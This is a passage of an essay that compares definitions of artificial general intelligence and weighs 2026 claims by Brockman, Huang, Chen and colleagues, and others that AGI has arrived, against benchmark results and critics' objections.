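These models are no longer "masters of none." GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI credits it with helping to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. That result was new, so it could not have been copied from the internet. Marcus could answer that such successes depend on automatic checking and tools, and he did credit tools and harnesses with much of the progress in the METR graph. That explains how the systems got good at mathematics, but even with a proof checker, a shallow system would still need to find a proof worth checking.

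His complaint about reliability has held up better. He wrote that people should still be in the loop in most cases, and if a model fully completes 44% of long computer tasks, someone has to check every one. The judgement tasks in METR's update and Luna's handling of the rota also fit his description of answers that sound right but miss the point. The evidence on guessing since 2025 is mixed. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 guessed when they should have asked, but in OpenAI's demonstration GPT-6 Astra asked about the career change before it built anything.

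"Shallow" is the less accurate half of Marcus's label because it implies that the systems lack depth equally everywhere. The 2026 results show great depth in some fields and surprising gaps in others, sometimes within the same job. This unevenness makes the systems more useful than the label suggests but also harder to supervise, since someone who has watched a model prove a theorem has little reason to expect it to forget to staff a shop.

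## Where do published definitions draw the line to general AI?

A system that can prove theorems but leaves a shop without staff is far above human level in some respects and below it in others. Whether it counts as general AI depends on how a definition weighs strengths against weaknesses, which people it uses for comparison and which tasks it includes. The best-known definitions differ on all of these points, so the same system can count as general AI under one definition but not another.

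### Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) describes stages on the way to AGI, modeled on SAE's levels of driving automation, instead of a single threshold. It rates a system on two scales. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

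| Level | Compared with people | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
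| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so the comparison group for English writing is people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI comes closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

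The rating covers metacognitive abilities (those that concern a system's own thinking), such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. It depends on what a system could do, so a system qualifies even if the law or its owner's caution keeps it out of the workplace.

Morris and colleagues would classify even a Level 5 car, one that could drive wherever a person could, as narrow AI at the Exceptional or Superhuman level. Chollet used the same hypothetical car as an example of broad generalization. These classifications are compatible because Morris and colleagues count kinds of task, of which driving is one, whereas Chollet's scale measures how well a system copes with surprises inside its field. A grid with only narrow and general columns has no place for applied broad intelligence, so a robotaxi that found its way around a fireworks crowd would be in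 the same column as a spelling checker.

The rating is less obvious for tool-using models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd writes that a 2025 update of the DeepMind paper still listed no Competent AGI, and agrees that this was still true of early 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Todd considered them worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and poor at dealing with people who try to cheat them and at learning from experience over more than about a week. Todd's list of weaknesses also included playing a children's *Pokémon* game, but Claude Fable 5 has since finished one.

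Whether a model of late 2026 is Competent AGI depends on what share of cognitive tasks it must perform at the Competent level, which Morris and colleagues never fix. They require "most" tasks, but they also expect the pass mark on a future benchmark to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, because people are also inconsistent across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. If a bare majority is enough, GPT-6.2 Astra could well qualify, since an earlier OpenAI model won or tied 83% of comparisons with experienced professionals on office work. It almost certainly doesn't qualify if the pass mark is 90%, which is closer to what Morris and colleagues expect. In August the best model fully completed only 44% of the long computer jobs in OSWorld 2.0, and nobody has shown a model getting steadily better at a job through its own experience, which is part of learning new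 skills.

They didn't build the benchmark themselves, but Burnell and colleagues at the same laboratory have since proposed a taxonomy of abilities and a way to test them. Forrester, a consultancy, uses the same words differently. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* calls GPT-6 Astra "competent AGI" on Forrester's own four-stage scale, where the first stage means being effective within a specific domain under close supervision.

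### A column for broad AI

Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, add a column called "Broad" between narrow and general. It covers diverse and complex tasks across multiple domains. They are mainly interested in systems that are expert at something and passable at nearly everything else, which they call specialized generalists, and they describe three stages:

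1. The system does better than 90% of skilled adults in one domain and at least as well as an unskilled person across a wide range of other non-physical tasks.
2. It is competent at about 20% of the tasks that come up in everyday life and work. Zhang and colleagues assume, from the 80/20 rule, that these would cover nearly 80% of typical situations.
3. It handles about 90% of tasks at expert level, and its general ability lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles of skilled adults.

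In 2024 they thought medical systems built on language models, such as Med-Gemini, were approaching the first stage. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, is clearly past it and probably past the second. This column suits jagged models better than the original grid does, because it rates a model's strongest abilities separately from its ordinary level.

Driving is one domain, however, so a robotaxi stays in the narrow column no matter how flexibly it drives. Zhang and colleagues also use "broad" in a second sense. They call the whole era of large language models "Artificial Broad Intelligence" because these models learn by predicting text and need far fewer human-labelled examples. In that sense, a system is broad because of how its developers trained it, regardless of how it behaves in unforeseen situations.

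### Ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem of listing every task by testing the abilities behind them. Each of their ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a system with all 100 is an AGI. They scored two models:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
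| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe a historical event without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
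| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Full marks represent someone who is highly proficient in every area on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues point out means more than having a college degree. However, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the list excludes six physical or sensory domains that belong to the underlying theory of human abilities.

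Newer models seem to have no official scores. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, still used their published table.

A few of the points have probably changed since. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a one-point item that resembles the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which the player sorts cards by a hidden rule, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), GPT-5 sorted about 83% of the cards correctly in one version of the test and 82% in another, and worked out six and eight rules respectively. Counting these results would add at most one point to its score.

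Memory could make a bigger difference. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score better with an agent harness, "especially for memory", but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and search as workarounds for missing memory, so they might not give points for a harness that saves notes to files. The same system's score could therefore differ by up to ten points depending on who marks it.

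Nobody has scored a self-driving car. It could earn points for recognizing what its cameras see and for reacting quickly, but hardly any for reading, mathematics or general knowledge, and almost none for driving itself through an unfamiliar city. It would therefore score far below GPT-5 and probably below GPT-4.

### What the average hides

The total is an average, so strong abilities can make up for weak ones. Suppose a future model gets full marks for nine abilities but can't store new memories. Its score would be (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%, which would seem close to human level, but a model like this working as a bookkeeper would have to find out every morning who its clients are. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case and recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

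A system's average reaches 100% only if it gets full marks everywhere, so the average can't mislead anyone at that line. Lower averages can, for instance if people read 57% as a sign that more than half the work is done. A line at 95% is also unlikely to mislead, because a model with no memory storage can't get past 90%. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports Khoja's forecast of a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast therefore assumes that developers will solve at least half of the memory storage problem. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps but think memory storage needs a breakthrough, perhaps as big as the one that led to reasoning models. Khoja later added a note to the article reporting more confidence in the forecast because of newer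 models.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different way of combining the scores, which penalizes imbalance. It uses the generalized mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, this is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula is the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores), and as *p* approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(*p*) over *p* from −1 to 1 to get a single coherence score.

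The first two columns of figures below are Fourati's and are based on a GPT-5 total one point higher than the published one. The last column gives the results of the same method for the imaginary model with nine full marks and a zero.

| Measure | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Nine full marks, one zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 81 |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 | 25 |
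| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 | 38 |

A model that looks 90% of the way to AGI by the ordinary average is only 38% of the way there by Fourati's measure. That corrects the impression the average gives, but the exact figures don't mean much. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth, and GPT-5's 16% depends on that choice. It would be about 31% with a thousandth and about 8% with a billionth. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice because it averages over many exponents.

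The coherence score is very sensitive to an ability's score rising from zero. Fourati simulates a model like GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage instead of zero. The ordinary average rises by three points, but the coherence score more than doubles, from 24% to about 55% by the formula. A modest memory might make that much difference to what a system can do, but this would need to be tested in experiments.

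Fourati also checks the scores against outside evidence. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to its 24% than to its 58%. The match now looks like a coincidence, because ARC puzzles don't depend on remembering anything from the day before, and OpenAI's models passed 90% on them within a year without a solution to the memory problem.

A harder objection is that some abilities are more essential than others. A deaf adult who got zero for auditory processing and full marks for the rest would have a coherence score of 38%, the same as the model with no memory storage, yet nobody would doubt that this person has general intelligence. People can usually work around deafness by reading, writing or signing. An inability to form new memories is much harder to work around, because learning a job requires forming them. Weighting all abilities equally and penalizing every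 zero equally hides this difference.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter, from 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the work a system does and doesn't specify what abilities that work requires. Among the several definitions compared in Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence*, OpenAI's is the only one that mentions economic value and the only one that requires a system to outperform people, not just match them. Morris and colleagues think OpenAI's definition corresponds roughly to their Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent.

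Economic value gives the OpenAI Charter's definition a measure that the others lack, but the measure has gaps. Some signs of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. Proving that a system outperforms people at most jobs might also require putting it into those jobs, which laws and customers could prevent. The Charter doesn't settle whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues doubt that it does, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. If physical work does count, software alone would be far from meeting the definition, however good it is at desk work.

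Todd reads the definition to mean that employers would have to prefer the AI to a person for almost any job, and says this is clearly not yet true. Evidence from later in 2026 supports his conclusion, mainly because the definition requires the AI to be "autonomous". Models often beat professionals on a single task that someone has specified for them. But OpenAI's agents often can't finish a research task of a few hours without help, and people had to keep stepping in at the AI-run shop in San Francisco.

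Waymo's car fits the wording better within its one occupation. On mapped city streets it drives without anybody at the wheel and has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Driving alone isn't "most economically valuable work", but the Charter refers to "systems" in the plural. Under a literal reading, a robotaxi, a warehouse robot and several hundred other specialized systems could satisfy the definition together, although none of them could learn a job outside its own field. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, but the wording doesn't require any one system to be general.

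OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has become less attached to a sharp line for AGI. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and expected people to disagree even about the year it arrives.

### Problems that ordinary people can solve

Legg has defined an AGI in much the same way since the early 2000s, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Legg now calls this threshold "minimal AGI". Its comparison group is less demanding than those in the other definitions, because a typical person is neither an expert nor the median member of a profession. But a typical person can do a very large number of cognitive tasks, and a minimal AGI would have to do them all.

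Chollet turned a similar idea into a practical test in 2025, which Marcus quotes. On this test, AGI has arrived when it is "no longer easy to come up with problems" that regular people can solve without training but AI can't. Legg, who had been saying the same within DeepMind for at least ten years, added only that the problems must be cognitive. Both thought in 2025 that AI hadn't passed this test.

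The test needs no list of tasks or weights, and developers can't train for it in advance because people keep inventing new problems. Its weakness is that "easy" depends on who is looking and how hard they try. The ARC tests give some idea of how the search for new problems is going. People can still invent new kinds of puzzle, but the games of ARC-AGI-3 were too hard for the leading models for only about six months.

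Everyday work is a better place than puzzles to look for tasks that people can do and models can't. Luna, the San Francisco agent, didn't manage to remember for several months that a shop needs at least one person on the rota, which somebody with no management training could do. However, Luna ran on an older model. Chollet's word was also "infeasible", and a model that completes some long jobs has shown that such jobs are feasible, even though it may not finish the next one. If unreliability doesn't count as failure, the models of late 2026 are close to passing. Marcus's 2022 definition requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to" human intelligence, which the same models clearly fail to meet.

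Learning over time is probably the best remaining example of an easy problem. Almost anyone who starts an unfamiliar job is better at it after three months, but nobody has shown a model improving this way without being rebuilt. The people who brought the term "artificial general intelligence" into research in the 2000s meant a human-like ability to generalize from experience to very different situations. Goertzel, whom Marcus also quotes, thought in 2025 that no system built around a language model came remotely close to this. Given the results on ARC-AGI-3, "remotely" is now hard to defend, at least for puzzles.

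A self-driving car doesn't meet Legg's definition, since it can't do arithmetic or answer a letter. Legg's restriction to cognitive problems also matters for language models. Without it, a model with no robot body would fail because it can't do physical tasks such as making coffee.

### Where the verdicts come apart

The table gives verdicts for the tool-using models of late 2026 and for Waymo's cars. Where nobody has published a rating, the verdict is a judgement based on the evidence above.

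| Definition | What it measures | Where AGI begins | Tool-using model | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance and range of tasks | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Emerging, or Competent if a bare majority of tasks is enough | Narrow |
| Levels with a "Broad" column | Expert skills plus a general minimum | 90th percentile across a wide range of tasks | Broad | Narrow |
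| Ten human abilities | Average over abilities | 100% | Not AGI (GPT-5: 57%; no newer score) | Not AGI |
| Coherence score | Balance between abilities | 100% | Not AGI (GPT-5: 24%) | Not AGI |
| OpenAI's Charter | Paid work | Better than people at most of it, with high autonomy | Not AGI | Not AGI, though it fits for one occupation |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks people typically do | All of them | Not AGI, mainly because of long tasks and learning | Not AGI |
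| Chollet's practical test | How easily people find problems AI can't solve | When it stops being easy | Close on puzzles, not on learning a job | Not AGI |

Much of the disagreement about the models comes from which people they are compared with. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics and tasks. They set no standard of performance, whereas Morris and colleagues did and rated the same models as Emerging. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, found that only a performance-based definition could support the claim that systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI. Comparing the models with skilled adults rather than adults in general raises the standard a lot in law or mathematics, where most people know little, but hardly at all for keeping a rota,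 the kind of task on which the models still fall short.

The choice of tasks matters more in 2026 than it did in 2023. On self-contained assignments that take a few hours, models now match or beat professionals often enough to meet several of these definitions. They meet none if the tasks also include assignments that last for weeks or require getting better with practice. Neither kind of task is more typical of ordinary work. A payroll clerk, for example, spends most of the day on short assignments, but is valuable after a year because of what they have learned along the way.

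Definitions of general AI that exclude physical work favor language models over self-driving cars. They leave out the tasks a model can't do without a body, but also most of what is impressive about a car that drives itself. Including physical work wouldn't make the car general, but it would leave language models much further from qualifying. For example, one of the five test tasks Marcus proposed in 2022 is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

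Whether a system with uneven abilities counts as general depends on how a definition combines results across tasks. An average lets strong results offset weak ones, a minimum counts only the worst result, and "most tasks" lies somewhere in between. People's abilities are uneven too, so a strict minimum over enough tasks would disqualify every human. That is a good reason to reject the minimum as a general rule, but it doesn't justify overlooking a score of zero in an ability as basic as learning.

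## Is general AI already here?

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models had become general. The models still made mistakes in simple arithmetic at the time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dates the arrival of general AI to about September 2026, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Other researchers say it hasn't arrived. All of them are mostly talking about the same kind of system, so some of the disagreement must be about what the term means.

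### The argument from language

Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A narrow system does only the tasks its engineers planned for, even if there are many of them.
2. A language model can take on almost any task that someone can describe in words, including tasks its engineers never imagined.
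3. How well a system does its tasks is a separate matter from how many kinds it can take on.
4. Language models are therefore general, even if they do some things badly.

The main evidence for the second step is that models can pick up a task from the prompt alone. The essay's example is "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. Nobody trains models to find these, but a model given the definition can try, and might answer "love" and "hate".

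Agüera y Arcas restated the argument to Musser in September 2026, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He thinks that mastering language brings a much broader ability, because predicting the next word of any text takes a lot of knowledge about the world as well as grammar. People who lose language through brain damage may still do mathematics and play chess, but he replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. He also distinguishes skill from generality, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general.

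Generality requires some minimum of skill, though, so the two can't be completely independent. A program that answered every request with random words would accept any request, but nobody would call it general. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig seem to accept that some skill is required, because they say the models perform "competently" at nearly any information task with a measurable result. That claim was doubtful in 2023, when Morris and colleagues rated the same chatbots as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. It is much easier to defend now for tasks of a few hours.

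In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) put the essay in a long line of premature announcements, going back to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. That history is a good reason to check such claims carefully, but it isn't evidence about what any particular model can do.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They concluded that, by reasonable standards, current language models already have general intelligence. They take people as the clearest examples of it. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want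 to judge machines the same way.

They define general intelligence as enough breadth (ability in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work) combined with enough depth, meaning more than superficial performance in each. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level** means basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people.
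- **Expert level** means gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level** means revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues don't require this, because hardly any human has made one.

Chen and colleagues think the leading models meet the first two tiers. Much of the rest of their comment is about requirements that critics want to add, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of these passages. Some critics object that models don't act unless someone prompts them. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it only answered questions. Others object that models have no body, and the comment gives the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.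 Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that models make things up, but reply that people have false memories too.

Each of these replies is reasonable by itself, but the examples show only that an intelligent being can lack initiative, a working body, or efficient learning, and a language model lacks all three. Hawking, for instance, had goals of his own and learned physics from far less text than a language model is trained on.

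Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues begin with a human standard, "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", but later call it a human bias to expect physical abilities. They could fix this by explicitly excluding physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do. Another reader, Will Conner, objected that general intelligence may require a system to form new goals when its situation changes, and that the Oracle example gives no reason to think otherwise.

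The tiers also rely mostly on evidence from conversations and self-contained problems. A person who passed a job interview and a written test with top marks would meet both tiers without having done any of the job.

### What Brockman and Huang meant

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He ended by welcoming the reporters to "the AGI era". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and a claim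 about a spiritual concept can't be tested.

Earlier in the year Brockman had been more definite, telling an interviewer that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He said AGI would still be jagged, but its lowest level of ability would be high enough for almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. GPT-6 Astra didn't meet that standard, since it still failed most of the ordinary office processes in AutomationBench. But scores on that test were rising quickly, and Brockman was predicting what people would say looking back a few years later.

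Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said more than once that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He reasoned that Fridman had required the company to reach a billion dollars but not to last. An agent might create a simple app that a few billion people each bought for 50 cents, he said, and the business could then fail. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

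If people launch millions of agents and one has a hit, the number of attempts explains it better than any agent's ability. Keeping a business running is a better test, and the AI-run shop in San Francisco has needed a lot of human help to do that.

On an earnings call in August, Huang said that AGI had arrived "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*. By 2026 hardly anyone disputed that models were good at many tasks, which is a much weaker property than being general. After the Astra launch he posted, without qualification, that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips OpenAI used to train the model. Huang and Brockman both profit from the belief that AGI is here, so their opinion alone is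 weak evidence.

### A broad scope that is still closed

Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, accepts that language models have an enormous range and still classifies them as narrow. His argument in *Generative AI vs. AGI* runs like this:

1. A general system can apply what it has learned to contexts very different from any it has met.
2. A language model can do kinds of task for which the internet contains examples.
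3. It can't go far beyond them.
4. Its scope is therefore closed, even though it is broader than any one person's.

Goertzel supports this with a historical comparison. He argues that a model trained on everything written in the 1920s would still be limited to the tasks of that decade, whereas people went on to invent many of the tasks they now write about online.

But this compares one model with a whole civilization over a century. Most people never invent a new kind of task either, but they can usually learn one that somebody else invented. It would be fairer to ask whether a model can do that.

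ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing this, because its games were a new kind of task in March 2026. The early results fitted Goertzel's argument very well, because models mistook the new games for old ones and so seemed to know only the tasks they had examples of. But by September GPT-6 Astra was playing the games well.

Goertzel could answer that OpenAI may have trained the model on similar games, which would make its scope larger without making it open. Claude Opus 5's much smaller gains on the private Witness games give this answer some support. But the answer weakens his original claim, which in 2023 tied the limit to the state of human knowledge on the internet when the model was trained. If developers can add a new kind of task within six months, the remaining limit is that the model can't widen its scope by itself.

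The proofs of open problems challenge Goertzel's argument less than they may seem to, because the argument is about kinds of task, and proving theorems is a familiar kind.

Under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports about the *Nature* comment, commenters argued over a more technical version of the claim. One said there were strong theoretical reasons to think that language models only interpolate, filling gaps between examples and never going beyond them, but thought most human work, including science, was interpolation too. Another replied that the distinction is hard to apply. When thousands of numbers describe each example, almost any new one falls outside the range of the old ones in some respect, so by a strict definition the models extrapolate all the time. Theory is therefore unlikely to settle the matter without trying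 the models on new tasks.

Goertzel raised a different complaint more recently, telling Musser in September that Astra only speeds up work he could do without it and that it lacks a creative spark. This test compares the model with a researcher who has worked on AI for decades, and most people would fail it despite being generally intelligent.

### Too much data, too much power

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power for the simplest question, as the models do. It would be much more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better.

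Chen and colleagues argue that the amount of data a system needs doesn't affect how intelligent it is, since a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess skill, but the dispute is about intelligence, and most people would expect the faster learner to pick up the next game faster too. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and on that definition Bach is right that the amount of data matters.

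A better reply separates a model's training from what it can do afterwards. GPT-6 Astra trained on an enormous amount of data before it played ARC's games, but with OpenAI's settings it then learned them in fewer moves than the human baseline. Elisa Freschi, commenting at Daily Nous, thought the simplest explanation for the gap between babies and models was that babies recognize patterns while models depend on the sheer quantity of data. The ARC result is hard to explain if models depend only on quantity.

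A weaker objection concerns computing power. One commenter on Leiter Reports proposed comparing people and machines only at equal energy use and size. The commenter likened the usual comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. But an airliner also burns far more energy than a bird, and it flies. If engineers found a way to run Astra on a tenth of the electricity, it would give the same answers at lower cost, and it would be strange to call it more intelligent.

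Bach's standard is also higher than human level. Most researchers would call a system superintelligent if it had read far less than a person but learned much better.

### Things an eight-year-old can do

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, responded to OpenAI in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh also thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, and that ARC-AGI-3 covers only one part of it, the ability to reason about something unfamiliar.

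Walsh gave no example of a trivial thing, but the discussion at Leiter Reports contains one. In a test by the statistician Gary Smith, models had to draw a possum and label five parts of its body. They drew the possum well but placed the labels more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Examples like this often become outdated quickly. Another commenter attributed the failure to how developers had attached image software to language models, and expected them to fix it within one to three years.

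Chen and colleagues would say that Walsh is asking for too much, because no individual person has every human ability. People also have blind spots, such as finding the longest route through a set of points. So one silly failure can't rule out general intelligence in a model, any more than an optical illusion can in a person. A missing ability matters more if a lot of other work depends on it, as with keeping track of a long task.

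### Can a system be general and unreliable?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models of 2023 with ENIAC, which they describe as the first true general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were faster, more reliable and easier to use, but ENIAC already had the essential property that users could program it for any kind of calculation. If the comparison holds, a model can be general and still make many mistakes, and its unreliability is an engineering problem.

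I don't think the comparison with ENIAC holds completely. When a calculation failed, ENIAC's operators could repair the machine and rerun the program, and a correct program would then give the right answer. Giving a language model more time doesn't have the same effect. Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 when testers let it reason for longer.

A child is a better comparison. An eight-year-old would be unreliable at nearly any job and do far worse than Astra on most tests, yet everyone agrees that the child has general intelligence. So unreliability doesn't rule out generality. But a child who keeps practising will probably stop making this month's mistakes by next year, while a model that can't learn from its work will keep repeating its mistakes until its developers release a new one. Luna, for example, kept approving days off that left the shop without staff.

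An open-ended but unreliable system is therefore general in a real sense, but only in the range of tasks it can attempt, which is close to what Marcus called "broad, shallow intelligence". There would be a much stronger case for calling a system general if it also learned from its mistakes, even if it started out just as unreliable.

### Is it only an imitation?

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, a reply to the *Nature* comment, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects to defining intelligence by the tasks a system can do, because a good enough imitation would satisfy the definition. This objection would apply even if the models never made a mistake. He compares the definition to one of gold as "a yellow metal", which is useless to a miner trying to tell gold from pyrite.

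In his view, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to the next. He argues that computers can't do this because they respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, a distinction he takes from Searle. He thinks better programs only make the imitation more convincing. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks can't become real magic however good they get, because sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method.

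Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered this type of criticism in 2023. They call it prescriptive because it demands that a system be built in a certain way as well as pass the test. If passing isn't enough, they say, critics should improve the test. Feser would reply that no test of behaviour could be enough, which makes his position hard to argue against. A reader of his blog asked whether there is anything a computer could never do if he is right. Such a limit could be checked, but without one, his objection has no bearing on what AI systems will be able to do. Another reader asked how people come to understand meaning, since they also learn language through physical signals.

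At Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related argument that depends more on facts. He says a big enough look-up table could give a sensible reply to any typed message, but the only intelligence involved would belong to the people who wrote it. So both a machine's behaviour and what we know about how it works are evidence of whether it is intelligent. Maudlin accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe. A language model is far smaller, so it can't store a reply to every message and has to work most of them out. That makes it unlike the look-up table, though it doesn't prove that the model is intelligent.

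Feser's argument also doesn't help to classify AI systems. He denies that a chess program has even narrow intelligence. If he is right, no AI system should be called intelligent, but a chess program and Astra still differ just as much in the range of tasks they can do.

### Facts or words?

To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, we can give everyone the same definition and see who still disagrees. Suppose they all used Brockman's earlier one, which covers almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Brockman and Walsh would still disagree, because Walsh expects to find easy tasks that Astra fails. This is a dispute about facts, and for now the scores on office work support Walsh. Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel also disagree about a factual question, how far the models can go beyond the kinds of task in their training. The 2026 results strengthened Agüera y Arcas's case, at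 least for puzzles.

Bach and Chen could agree on every figure for data and electricity use and still disagree about whether general AI is already here, because only Bach thinks efficiency is part of intelligence. In March, Huang believed both that AGI had arrived and that 100,000 agents couldn't build Nvidia. These beliefs are consistent only because Fridman's definition of AGI required so little.

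Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to judge the claims about Astra. That seems too pessimistic, because anyone can check a claim against the definition its author gave. Brockman's claim doesn't meet his own earlier definition, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim fits theirs fairly well.

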